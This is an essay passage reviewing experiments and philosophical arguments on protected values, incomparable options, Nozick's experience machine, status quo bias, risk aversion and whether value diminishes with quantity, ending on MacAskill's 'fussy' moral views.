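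In the experiment with the dam, some people had to look for such benefits in only half of the cases. Their refusals fell from 48% to 34% in those cases and stayed at about 46% in the others. This shows that people sometimes refused because they hadn't thought of an exception. But most of the exceptions they found traded like for like, such as species for species or lives for lives. Across 51 refusals, people proposed 20 trades of this kind and only 9 for something different. Someone who would sacrifice one species to save ten may still refuse to sacrifice any for money, so most of these counterexamples are consistent with absolute priority over money.

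Baron and Leshner's experiment on small probabilities comes closer to the test that Mina faced. They asked 49 people to decide, as regulators, whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species. The possible benefits ranged from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each pair of harm and benefit, people rated their willingness to approve the wheat at various probabilities, then said which general statements they agreed with. The table shows the share of cases in which they approved when the benefit was certain.

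| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Holding a protected value here mostly meant saying that the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm. The approvals in 43% of these cases are therefore hard to reconcile with what people said, unless they treated a risk of 1 in 10 million as zero. In the other 57%, people didn't approve the wheat even at the smallest risk, so the formula Y/p applies to them. They may give absolute priority to avoiding harm, or they may accept harm only in exchange for a very large benefit. The wheat's benefits also make the answers harder to interpret, because somebody who accepts a risk of deaths in order to feed malnourished children is again trading lives for lives.

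A final experiment also varied the amount of harm. People were more willing to accept smaller harms, although people with protected values usually claim that the amount makes no difference. People also accepted harms to their protected values about twice as often (36% against 18%) if they rated specific risks before stating their general values. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

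That may be too strong, since many refusals survived every challenge. *No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* also found that describing the same outcomes positively rather than negatively changed the choices of people with few protected values, but not those of people with strong ones. On that measure, the second group's preferences were more stable than most of those in the last section.

### Two careers and a small raise

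Incomparability needs a different kind of argument, because someone who can't compare two options may still pick one. Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses a similar pair of careers in what she calls the small-improvement argument. Applied to Raz's case, it goes like this:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
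2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical career.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good.

The conclusion follows because, if the careers were equal, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The same argument works for her preferences if we replace "better than" with "preferred to".

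All three premises could be true if the person has no exact view of how much creativity matters. Suppose law scores 8 for pay and 2 for creativity, while music scores 2 and 8. Any weight on creativity between 40% and 60% seems reasonable to her, with the rest on pay, and she ranks one career above another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. Law scores higher at 40% and music scores higher at 60%, so she ranks neither above the other. A raise that takes law's pay score to 8.2 improves law at every weight, but music still scores higher at 60%. A pay score above 11 would put law ahead at every weight. Two careers can therefore be incomparable even though a large enough raise would decide between them, whereas if creativity had absolute priority over pay, no raise could put law ahead.

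One objection is that one career may suit her better, but she can't tell which because nobody knows how thirty years in either would go. Premises 1 and 3 would then describe only what she can tell, not how the careers compare. This is a good objection to Raz's example, but it is weaker where there is little left to find out. For example, someone who has just eaten a pear and a piece of cheese may say that neither tasted better, and that a slightly riper pear wouldn't have tasted better than the cheese.

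Other critics appeal to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. "Better" may have borderline cases too. If the legal career is one, it is neither true nor false that it is better, so premise 1, which denies that it is better, isn't true. Nicolas Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this indeterminacy. Gustafsson (2013) also argues that it fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. In the example with weights, a defender of vagueness would say that the range from 40% to 60% reflects how loosely we use "better". The person would hesitate over the same careers and ignore the same small raises on either view, so her choices can't show which view is right.

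John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument relies on a disputed principle about comparisons, and even Gustafsson offers a counterexample to it.

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that the careers are incomparable. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her argument starts from Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Mozart is clearly more creative than some bad sculptor, so he and the sculptor are comparable. We can get from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo through a series of slightly better sculptors, and Chang finds it implausible that one small step would make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. The argument's weakness is that similar reasoning would show that nobody is bald, since one hair never seems to make the difference.

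### Paying people to reveal that they can't choose

Experimenters can run something like the small-improvement argument with money. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered students in Maastricht a €15 prize for drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Urn A had a known chance of winning, which fell from 100% to zero in steps of five percentage points over 21 decisions. Each time, students could pick an urn or say they were indifferent and let a fair random device decide.

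Suppose a student treats urn B as equivalent to a 40% chance of winning. She can be indifferent when urn A also offers 40%, but she should then prefer urn A at 45%. So if she leaves the choice to chance at both 40% and 45%, she wasn't indifferent. Of 35 students, 48% left the choice to chance at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 others who made plainly bad choices in the first or last decision, but including them gave similar results.

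Carelessness doesn't explain this well. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a sure €7.50, 90% of a new group left the choice to chance at most once. A third group could win €20 from urn B. Suppose a student thinks the chance of winning from urn B is between 33% and 47%, and values money in proportion to its amount. The larger prize makes urn B worth as much to her as a 44% to 63% chance in urn A, so she should now hesitate at higher percentages. Significantly more students did leave the choice to chance when urn A offered a 55% or 60% chance.

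People might also like to randomize, perhaps because it feels like hedging between the urns. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl added an experiment to separate the two explanations. About half of the people who had shown the puzzling pattern fitted incomplete preferences, about a third fitted a taste for randomizing, and the rest fitted both. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, point out that this test relies on the assumption that anyone who can rank the options and still wants to randomize would pay something to do it.

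Halevy and colleagues tried to make fewer assumptions. They asked people to bet on which of two shapes was larger, and let them randomize between the two bets. People also gave the known chance of winning that they considered as good as each bet, and could answer with a range. If someone gives 45% to 55% for both bets and then mixes them half and half, their answers don't fit even very general theories in which people can rank all their options. Many choices fitted the standard theory, but those that didn't were often incompatible with these general theories too.

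These experiments concern vague beliefs, since everyone presumably wanted the money. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, looked for vague tastes as well. They asked 639 people online to compare gambles, such as one that paid $14 if a dictionary's word of the day was not a verb and $2 if it was. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them equally, or say they didn't know. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used them to predict which gamble each person would prefer in a new pair, and sometimes paid the person according to the predicted gamble. They ignored "don't know" answers when making these predictions.

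Over 50 comparisons, 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but these were only about 3% of all answers. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness came from people being unsure how much risk they liked. Uncertainty about the dictionary wasn't the main reason, since 36% of people who were sure of their estimate of the chance of a verb still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who weren't sure. Telling people the exact probability also didn't change the overall share.

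They also had everyone make the same comparisons without the last two options, and 95% of people reversed at least one clear ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti count this as indirect evidence of incompleteness, but with so many comparisons, carelessness alone could produce that figure. Someone who carelessly reverses 5% of her rankings has a 92% chance of reversing at least one in 50. Their better evidence is that reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people most often said "don't know". Halevy and colleagues object that the payment method doesn't guarantee honest answers, and that people who wanted to randomize couldn't teach the algorithm to do it for them.

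The small-improvement argument also assumes that people's rankings are transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports failures of both transitivity and completeness in the same data, and notes that nobody has built a standard model of choice under uncertainty that allows for both. If someone's rankings can be circular, the fact that a small raise doesn't make her prefer that career is weaker evidence that she couldn't compare the careers.

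Nobody has offered people real careers or friendships in such an experiment, and these are much harder to compare than bets of a few dollars on a dictionary word. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complicated and ambiguous, the share of people who said "don't know" at least once rose from 39% to 76%.

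## Do people want anything besides pleasant experience?

Someone who wouldn't give up a friendship for any sum of money may still want it only because she enjoys her friend's company. Everyday choices rarely show whether she wants anything more, since friends, achievements and knowledge usually bring pleasant experiences with them. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would provide the experiences without the things themselves. It stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she seems to be making a friend or writing a great novel. She chooses her experiences in advance, and once inside she doesn't know that they come from a machine.

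Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Someone who wanted only pleasant experience would plug in, because the machine offers more of it than ordinary life.
2. Most people would not plug in.
3. So most people want something besides pleasant experience.
4. What they want is contact with reality.
5. So contact with reality is good for people in itself, and hedonism about well-being is false.

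Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Philosophers have mostly argued about step 5. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, step 5 doesn't strictly follow from what most people want, since most people also want wealth and nobody is wrong for not wanting it. A claim about what people want needs only steps 1 to 4. The hard part is inferring "I value more than experience" from "I would not plug in", because people can refuse for many reasons.

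### Why someone might refuse

Suppose Ines refuses. What her refusal tells us depends on why she does it.

| Why Ines refuses | Does she want something besides pleasant experience? | Does she value contact with reality? |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the machine might break down | Not shown | Not shown |
| The thought of the tank upsets her now | Not shown | Not shown |
| She keeps what she has by mistake | Not shown | Not shown |
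| She is attached to the life she has | Yes | Not shown |
| She has children to look after | Yes | Not shown |
| She wants real friends, not convincing copies | Yes | Yes |

Ines would feel guilty about leaving her children, but the machine would remove that guilt as soon as she plugged in, so the fifth row is hard to explain as a disguised wish for pleasure. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. Even if he is right about where desires come from, someone who learned to love honesty because her parents rewarded it may now want honesty for its own sake.

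Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's 1974 case to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that about 34% of the refusers rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 10% added something to it, and 9% disliked having to come out every two years, as the 1974 version requires. If these groups don't overlap and we discard them all, about 31 refusals remain against 13 acceptances. Discarding them all may be too strict, because the 10% includes people who called the machine unnatural, which is close to the reason Nozick had in mind.

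Philosophers don't seem much better at accepting the story as told. In 2018, Guido Löhr gave several versions of it to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that ignored or embellished the story. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. One philosopher answered that his girlfriend would be sad. Nozick had told readers to ignore such worries, since other people could plug in too, so this answer is weak evidence about the value of reality. But it suggests that the philosopher wanted something besides his own pleasant experience.

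### Starting inside the machine

People also tend to keep what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% chose to keep their less reliable service, and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

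Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 checking for this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put this question to American students, with 24 students for each version. When told that their real life was in a maximum security prison, 21 of the 24 said they would stay in the machine. Half said they would stay when told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 59% when told only that their real life was not at all like the one they had known.

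The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13% when people imagined they were already in the machine, but it doesn't mention that this figure comes from a version in which leaving meant going to prison. Most people would want to avoid prison even if they valued reality, so the other two versions are better evidence. In those, the answers split roughly evenly.

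We can estimate how much of this is a pull towards the status quo with the method Goldin and Reck used for pension defaults. Suppose that Weijers's students and De Brigard's are alike, and that starting with an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. Then the 16% who would enter the machine from reality would also stay if they started inside, and the 41% who left it in the last version would also refuse to enter. The remaining 43% would keep whichever option they started with. Among the 57% whose answer doesn't depend on where they start, about 72% choose reality.

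The samples were small and the stories differ in more than the starting point, so these figures only illustrate how the status quo could sway a large share of people while most of the others still preferred reality. Weijers had argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse, but it may explain many refusals without explaining all of them.

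### Leaving friends behind

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine in De Brigard's versions also meant losing existing relationships, so some students may have chosen to stay for their friends. In Smith's own neutral version, which emphasized having to start again, 71% of a more varied group chose to stay.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how friends affect the choice to enter a machine. He offered 140 Americans a place in a machine that serves one person, with much more enjoyable experiences and improved versions of their favourite people. He told them to ignore the effects on anyone else, and 42% said they should accept. He told a second group, of 101 people, that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept.

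This explains many of the refusals more simply than a general love of reality does, but it doesn't support the view that people want only pleasant experience. The machine offered the experience of friendship in both versions, so if people followed the instruction to ignore the effects on others, some of them wanted the company of their actual friends. In the second group, 32% still refused, although they had no friends or family left to stay for.

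In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still points to status quo bias and risk aversion. He also discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. Second Life shows that people can care about places that aren't physical, but its users meet real people there, so it is a poor model of the experience machine.

People's answers also depend on what would give them the pleasant experiences. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of people would accept a machine, but 53% would accept a pill. A pill seems less strange, which suggests that some people refuse the machine because it is unfamiliar. But a pill also leaves people in touch with the world, so people who value that contact would also be more willing to accept it.

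### Trading reality for pleasure

Weijers also tried to write a version without these distractions. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and he must choose one for the rest of his life. Of about 80 students asked which would be best for Boris, 55% chose the machine. In an earlier experiment, Weijers had compared the half-and-half story with one in which a stranger is just offered the chance to plug in. The half-and-half history raised acceptance from 48% (45 of 93) to 60% (75 of 124). So neutralizing the status quo accounts for perhaps 12 of the 39 points between Boris's case and Nozick's. Even that may be too much, because nearly all of Boris's best experiences in the story also happened in the machine.

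Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that choosing the machine doesn't show that someone wants only pleasure. Suppose being in reality is worth 3 units to Ines and the machine offers 10 extra units of pleasure. She'll plug in even though she values reality. Her choice shows only that being in reality is worth no more than 10 units to her.

To remove the trade-off, Rowland told 81 people that Boris's two lives would be equally happy. Of these, 73 (90%) said that he should choose the real one. People couldn't answer that the choice made no difference, which is a serious flaw because a hedonist would give that answer. Rowland replies that people also explained their choices. Only one of the 73 thought it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself.

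Making the lives equally pleasant creates another problem, which philosophers call the freebie problem. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for Boris, because he loses no pleasure and there is a 1% chance that reality is good for him. Rowland's result makes it likely that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be tiny.

In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kimberly Inglis asked participants about a future in which every being that can feel is attached to a machine that produces constant bliss, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should want. But participants may have been judging what would be right for everyone, or imagining that the bliss would become boring, so their answers are weaker evidence of what they wanted for themselves.

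### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offer a general way to check for status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the status quo. They developed it for a debate about whether raising human intelligence would have bad consequences. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, we can ask whether reducing it would also make things worse. If she says yes, she should explain why the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. If she can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

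The idea is that a quantity with many possible values usually has only a few at which a small change in either direction is harmful, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one of them. Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to answer this challenge. Evolution may have set the quantity at a good level, as it plausibly did with the size of the heart. The burden of changing it may outweigh the benefit, or the risk may be too great. Or the change might turn existing people into different people, which wouldn't benefit them.

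Their double reversal test deals with the disruption that change causes. In the test, a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence will rise unless people do something to stop it. Hardly anyone would say they should poison the water again. Higher intelligence therefore seems to be an improvement, and the original objection to it looks like attachment to the status quo.

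The simple test works best for quantities that can move both ways. Suppose Ines spends ten hours a week in virtual reality games and thinks that both nine and eleven would be worse. We can ask what is special about ten. But someone who spends her whole life in reality can't have any more of it, so there is no opposite change to ask her about. De Brigard's version changes her starting point instead. Bostrom and Ord also warn that their test is less conclusive when the change is very large, as entering a machine for life would be.

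A deeper difficulty is that people may value the status quo itself. Bostrom and Ord describe students who received a mug or a chocolate bar at random. About 90% declined to swap it for the other. Bostrom and Ord grant that the students may have become attached to their gifts, and that this needn't be irrational. They set such attachments aside because their subject is ethical judgments, which shouldn't merely report what the judge happens to like. We can't do that, because we want to know what Ines likes. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

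This also changes what De Brigard's results could mean. Half of his students chose to stay in the machine over a millionaire's life in Monaco. If they expected Monaco to be more pleasant but stayed because they loved the life they had, they wanted something other than pleasant experience or reality. Their preference for the status quo counts against the view that people want only pleasant experience, unless it was a mistake, in which case it supports that view.

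### Can people report why they chose?

Weijers sorted refusals by the reasons people gave, and Rowland used such reasons in place of the missing answer. Both therefore relied on people knowing why they made their choices. Weijers acknowledges that some people may have invented a reason afterwards.

Experiments on choice blindness support this worry. In a study published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People detected about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the rejected woman had, such as her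 earrings.

The researchers later found the same effect with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012 they had 160 people fill in a survey of moral opinions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked the participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement.

In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, and some of the participants first had an interview that guided them back through the moment of choosing. They detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for participants who had no interview. People may have access to more of their reasons than they give in a quick answer.

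Choosing between two similar faces is also very different from deciding whether to spend the rest of one's life in a tank. Someone who misses a swapped photograph may have had only a slight preference, and she would surely notice a swap involving someone she loved. So choice blindness doesn't show that Ines is wrong to think she values reality. But it does make her statement "I want my life to be real" weaker evidence than it seems, particularly if she has just refused the machine and somebody has asked her why.

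People's general principles aren't much more reliable. Weijers has asked people whether an event can make their lives worse if they never experience its effects, directly or indirectly, and whether an insult behind their backs would do so if it never affected their experience. People answer both questions confidently but often contradict themselves.

### Learning what one wants

People may have to infer their values from how things feel, rather than observing them. On this account, the brain treats "what I value" as an unknown and uses pleasant and unpleasant feelings as evidence about it. For example, someone who enjoys an unfamiliar dish concludes that she values it. When she hears that it contains ant larvae, she feels disgusted and becomes less sure. Then she reflects that any insect in her mouth would disgust her, so the disgust is weak evidence about this dish, and she regains some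 of her confidence.

The last step is a common pattern in reasoning about causes, which statisticians call explaining away. Suppose Ines feels dread when she imagines the machine. She might feel it because she values reality or because she dreads any big change. Say she initially gives each cause a 50% chance, the two are independent, and she would feel dread if and only if at least one were true. The dread raises the probability that she values reality to 0.5/0.75, or about 67%. If she then remembers feeling the same dread before every move to a new house, and becomes certain that she dreads any big change, the probability falls back to 50%, and her dread of the machine is no longer evidence about whether she values reality.

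One point in favour of this account is that people talk as if they can be wrong about their values. They say that they thought they wanted to be a lawyer and then found out that they didn't. But they also say that they used to love the law and no longer do, which describes a change rather than a discovery. Critics of the account see no need for a hidden value that stays the same while a person's opinions about it change. If Ines tries a new food and dislikes it, she has learned something about the food. If she gives up an ideal that she held as a teenager, the simplest description is that her values changed.

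A defender can answer that the account describes how people think, and that people may reason as though they had such values even if they don't. When a television shows a computer-generated apple, no real apple exists, but viewers can still predict that a spot on its skin will be there a minute later. If half the screen turns blue, they'll blame the television, not the apple. Similarly, Ines can treat most of her feelings as evidence of a consistent set of values, and a few as interference.

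It is hard to decide which feelings are interference. If no real apple exists, nothing makes it wrong to say that half the apple turned blue. One person may take her dread of the machine as a sign of what she values, while another calls it a reflex and is happy to plug in as long as she forgets having done it. The defender accepts that there may be no evidence that settles this, and compares values to the temperature of a gas in a statistical model. Even knowing the speed of every particle leaves a little doubt about the temperature, but temperature is still a useful quantity. The doubt about a gas is so small, though, that people who start with different opinions end up with nearly the same estimate, whereas people considering the machine can end up on opposite sides.

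### Asking better questions

A survey could measure how much pleasure people would give up to stay out of the machine, as well as whether they would plug in. Suppose the machine offers Ines a life that feels like a 9 out of 10. If she would choose a real life that feels like a 7 but not one that feels like a 5, then staying out of the machine is worth between 2 and 4 points to her. The researchers could specify that both lives include her friends, remind her that the machine never fails, help her recall how she reached her answer, and ask her to imagine starting inside the machine.

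If she still gave up at least 2 points for reality from either starting point, doubt and habit would be poor explanations of her choice. She would appear to want something besides pleasant experience, most likely reality. She would now have this preference even if she had formed it while answering, as people may do when the framing of a question changes their choices.

Suppose instead that she gives up 2 points to stay in reality when she starts there, and 2 points to stay in the machine when she starts inside. If we count her attachment to her present life as a value, both answers can be right, and she wants more than pleasure. If we count it as a mistake, we have to choose a starting point where it wouldn't affect her answer. Boris's half-and-half life was an attempt to find one, but Ines has never lived that way, so she would have to guess what she would want if she had.

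## Does value keep rising as there is more of a good thing?

The proposed survey about the experience machine treated every point of pleasure as worth the same to Ines. But going from 5 to 6 might matter more to her than going from 8 to 9, and above some level, extra pleasure might not matter at all. People make similar claims about money, wildlife and the number of happy people in the world.

The value of a good is linear if every extra unit adds as much as the one before, and diminishing if each unit adds less. It is bounded if no amount of the good can raise it above some ceiling. Diminishing value can still be unbounded. A logarithm, for example, rises more and more slowly but eventually passes any number.

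### A coin toss for £100

Suppose Priya finds a sure £25 exactly as good as a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. The toss pays £50 on average, so she gives up half of that to avoid the risk. One explanation is that the value of money to her rises with the square root of the amount. Then £100 is worth 10 and £25 is worth 5, which is also the average value of the toss.

Another explanation is that every pound is worth the same to her but she dislikes risk, so she treats a 50% chance of a prize as though it were 25%. If she squares every probability in this way, the two explanations imply the same value for any gamble with a single prize. A chance p of winning £X is worth p² × £X to her, so a 10% chance of £1,000 is worth £10.

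A coin toss that pays either £100 or £36 can distinguish the two explanations. On the first, she values money by its square root. The square roots of the prizes are 10 and 6, which average 8, so the toss is worth £64 to her, the amount whose square root is 8. On the second, she counts the £36 she is sure to get in full and only a quarter of the extra £64 she might win, so the toss is worth £36 plus £16, or £52.

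Suppose she says £64. As with the shopper's loaves, she may still value every pound equally, because the square root could describe her caution about gambles rather than the value of money. No gamble could rule that out. We could ask her a risk-free question, such as whether going from nothing to £25 is as big an improvement as going from £25 to £100. The two are equal if the value of money rises with its square root, but the second is three times as big if every pound is worth the same. But her answer would be a stated preference, and she may have no clear idea how to compare the sizes of two improvements.

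### What small bets can't show

The square-root explanation also treats the prize as all the money Priya has. Suppose she has £10,000 in savings, and value rises with the square root of everything she owns. The toss for £100 or nothing is then worth £49.94 to her, because the curve is almost straight over such a small range. The curve would have to bend far more sharply to explain why she would settle for £25.

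Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that choosing a different curve doesn't solve this problem. If people rank gambles by average utility, even slight caution about modest bets implies absurd caution about large ones. For example, Priya would have to be absurdly cautious about large bets if she would turn down a coin toss to win £110 or lose £100 however rich she was, and if no pound were worth more to her than the one before it.

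1. Since she turns the bet down, the next £110 is worth no more to her than the last £100. So a pound at the top of this £210 range is worth at most 10/11 of a pound at the bottom.
2. The same is true at every level of wealth. If she became £21,000 richer, an extra pound would be worth less than 1/13,000 of what it is worth now.
3. These shrinking amounts have a finite sum. No gain, however large, can be worth more to her than £2,310 would be if every pound kept its present value.
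4. In the other direction, pounds become at least a tenth more valuable with each £210 she loses. By the same measure, losing £1,680 is at least as bad as losing £2,400.

Priya would therefore refuse a coin toss to win a billion pounds or lose £1,680. Hardly anyone who could afford the loss would refuse it. If Priya would take this bet but refuse the small one at any level of wealth, the falling value of money can't explain why she refuses the small one.

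The argument depends on her refusing the small bet at many levels of wealth, as Gelman (2005) emphasizes. If she needs her last £100 for this month's rent, the value of money might fall sharply at that point and hardly at all above it. Nobody can watch her choose at every level of wealth, so an observer has to ask her or guess.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj gave a different reply. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) summarizes their argument that the problem affects people who apply their utility function to their total wealth, but not those who apply it to their income. Priya could then use a square root for tonight's winnings and ignore her savings. This explains her choice, but the curve no longer describes how useful money is to her, since £100 buys the same things whether she wins it tonight or already had it. Rabin suspected that the main cause was loss aversion,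 the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

Dropping the assumption about average utility may not help either, because *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many theories that don't make it. The value of money may still level off over thousands or millions of pounds, but people's caution about small bets is poor evidence of how fast.

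### Paying to save birds

Researchers can use surveys to ask about larger amounts without involving a gamble. In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to estimate the damage in dollars using contingent valuation, a type of survey in which people say what they would pay for something that has no market price. It hired researchers to test the method.

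Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta. The questionnaire described a rule that would put covers over ponds of waste oil, so that migrating waterfowl wouldn't land in them and die. Each person read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and wrote down the most they would pay. The researchers excluded 29% of the responses, mostly because people gave no figure or wrote zero as a protest. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, gives the results:

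| Birds saved | Description of the share saved | Mean | Median | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

People would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. If these amounts measure value, saving more birds beyond the first 2,000 adds little value. But people may have valued each bird equally and paid little attention to the number. Each person saw only one version, so they had no other number to compare it with, and all three percentages sound small. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that people in such surveys are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which may depend very little on how many birds it saves.

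The dollar amounts are also unreliable. Desvousges and colleagues ran a second survey about responding to oil spills. When people were asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but when they had to name their own figure, only 3% offered that much.

Carson, who defends contingent valuation, objects that the survey about birds was done quickly in a shopping mall and that a few very large answers distorted the averages. After trimming extreme answers, he finds that people offered more to save a larger share of the birds, though he still counts the survey as evidence that people ignored the scale. But he also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, and the groups valuing larger amounts offered significantly more. These studies are strong evidence that people at least sometimes respond to scale in such surveys.

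The amount people offer to pay for something doesn't show how fast its value rises. Carson points out that economic theory predicts only that people will pay more for a larger amount, not how much more. In one survey he reanalysed, people offered an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, which together held about ten times as much land. They may have valued each additional acre less. But value could also have risen in proportion to the land, if people had limited money to spare or doubted that all 57 areas would be protected. Such doubt probably explains why people in another survey valued preserving every horse farm in Kentucky less than preserving three-quarters of them.

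Researchers may also vary the amount of one thing when people value another. People in California highly valued two successive rises in the level of Mono Lake but saw little benefit in a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers. People could have valued each extra tower as much as the last and still placed little value on the extra water.

Economists still disagree about what these surveys measure. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their first analysis left it unclear whether the amounts rose with the size of the spill. The OECD notes that the economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Hausman quoted earlier) still called the method "hopeless" in 2012, after thousands of studies.

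Other surveys ask for judgments instead of money, which avoids the problem of budgets. In experiments published in 2022, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred populations with more total happiness and populations with higher average happiness. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, the preference for a higher total became stronger. Doubling the number of equally happy people doubles the value if only the total matters and adds nothing if only the average matters. Someone who cares about both could hold a view anywhere in between.

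### Easygoing and fussy views

The number of people in the future could be far larger than any number in these surveys. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of that potential we would need to use for the future to go well. They discuss which moral views are plausible, not what most people want, but they rely partly on intuitions that many people share.

One way to measure the value of a future is with gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and a "best feasible" future, as good as the top 1 in 10,000 of the ways things could go, has a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. This definition doesn't separate risk aversion from diminishing value, so a view that is only risk-averse about the future will count as one on which value levels off.

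A future is "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if, on that view, many of the futures we might reach without especially trying for the best one would be mostly great. They call it fussy if very few would be. As a test case, they describe a common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, with a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little suffering. On an easygoing view, this future would be mostly great, and many people would probably agree.

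Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible views are fussy, starting with those on which value is linear. Humanity might eventually reach 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with something merely good would also fall far short if the best use of those resources created far more value than almost any other.

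The evidence for that second point is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky on moments of bliss worth years of ordinary life, though they suspect both of exaggerating. These reports suggest that a few experiences are much better than most, but we can't infer from them how good the experiences of very different minds might be. The point about the number of galaxies doesn't depend on these reports.

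A linear view also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would refuse this gamble. They might refuse because extinction would kill everyone now alive, but they would probably still refuse if extinction came painlessly in a few centuries. Their refusal is a reason to consider bounded views.

A bounded view might put its ceiling on the total value of the universe. Suppose x units of good have a value of x/(1 + x), which can never exceed 1. If humanity could add one unit to an otherwise empty universe, adding half a unit would achieve 67% of the possible gain. But if alien civilisations had already created 1,000 units, adding half a unit would achieve only 50.02% of it. A small enough part of any smooth curve is almost straight, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the universe probably contains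 so much else of value that humanity could only ever move along a tiny part of the curve. The view would then be linear in practice, and therefore fussy.

This step relies on a guess about aliens. It also fails if the universe contains an infinite amount of good, because the universe's value would already be at its upper limit and nothing humanity did could raise it.
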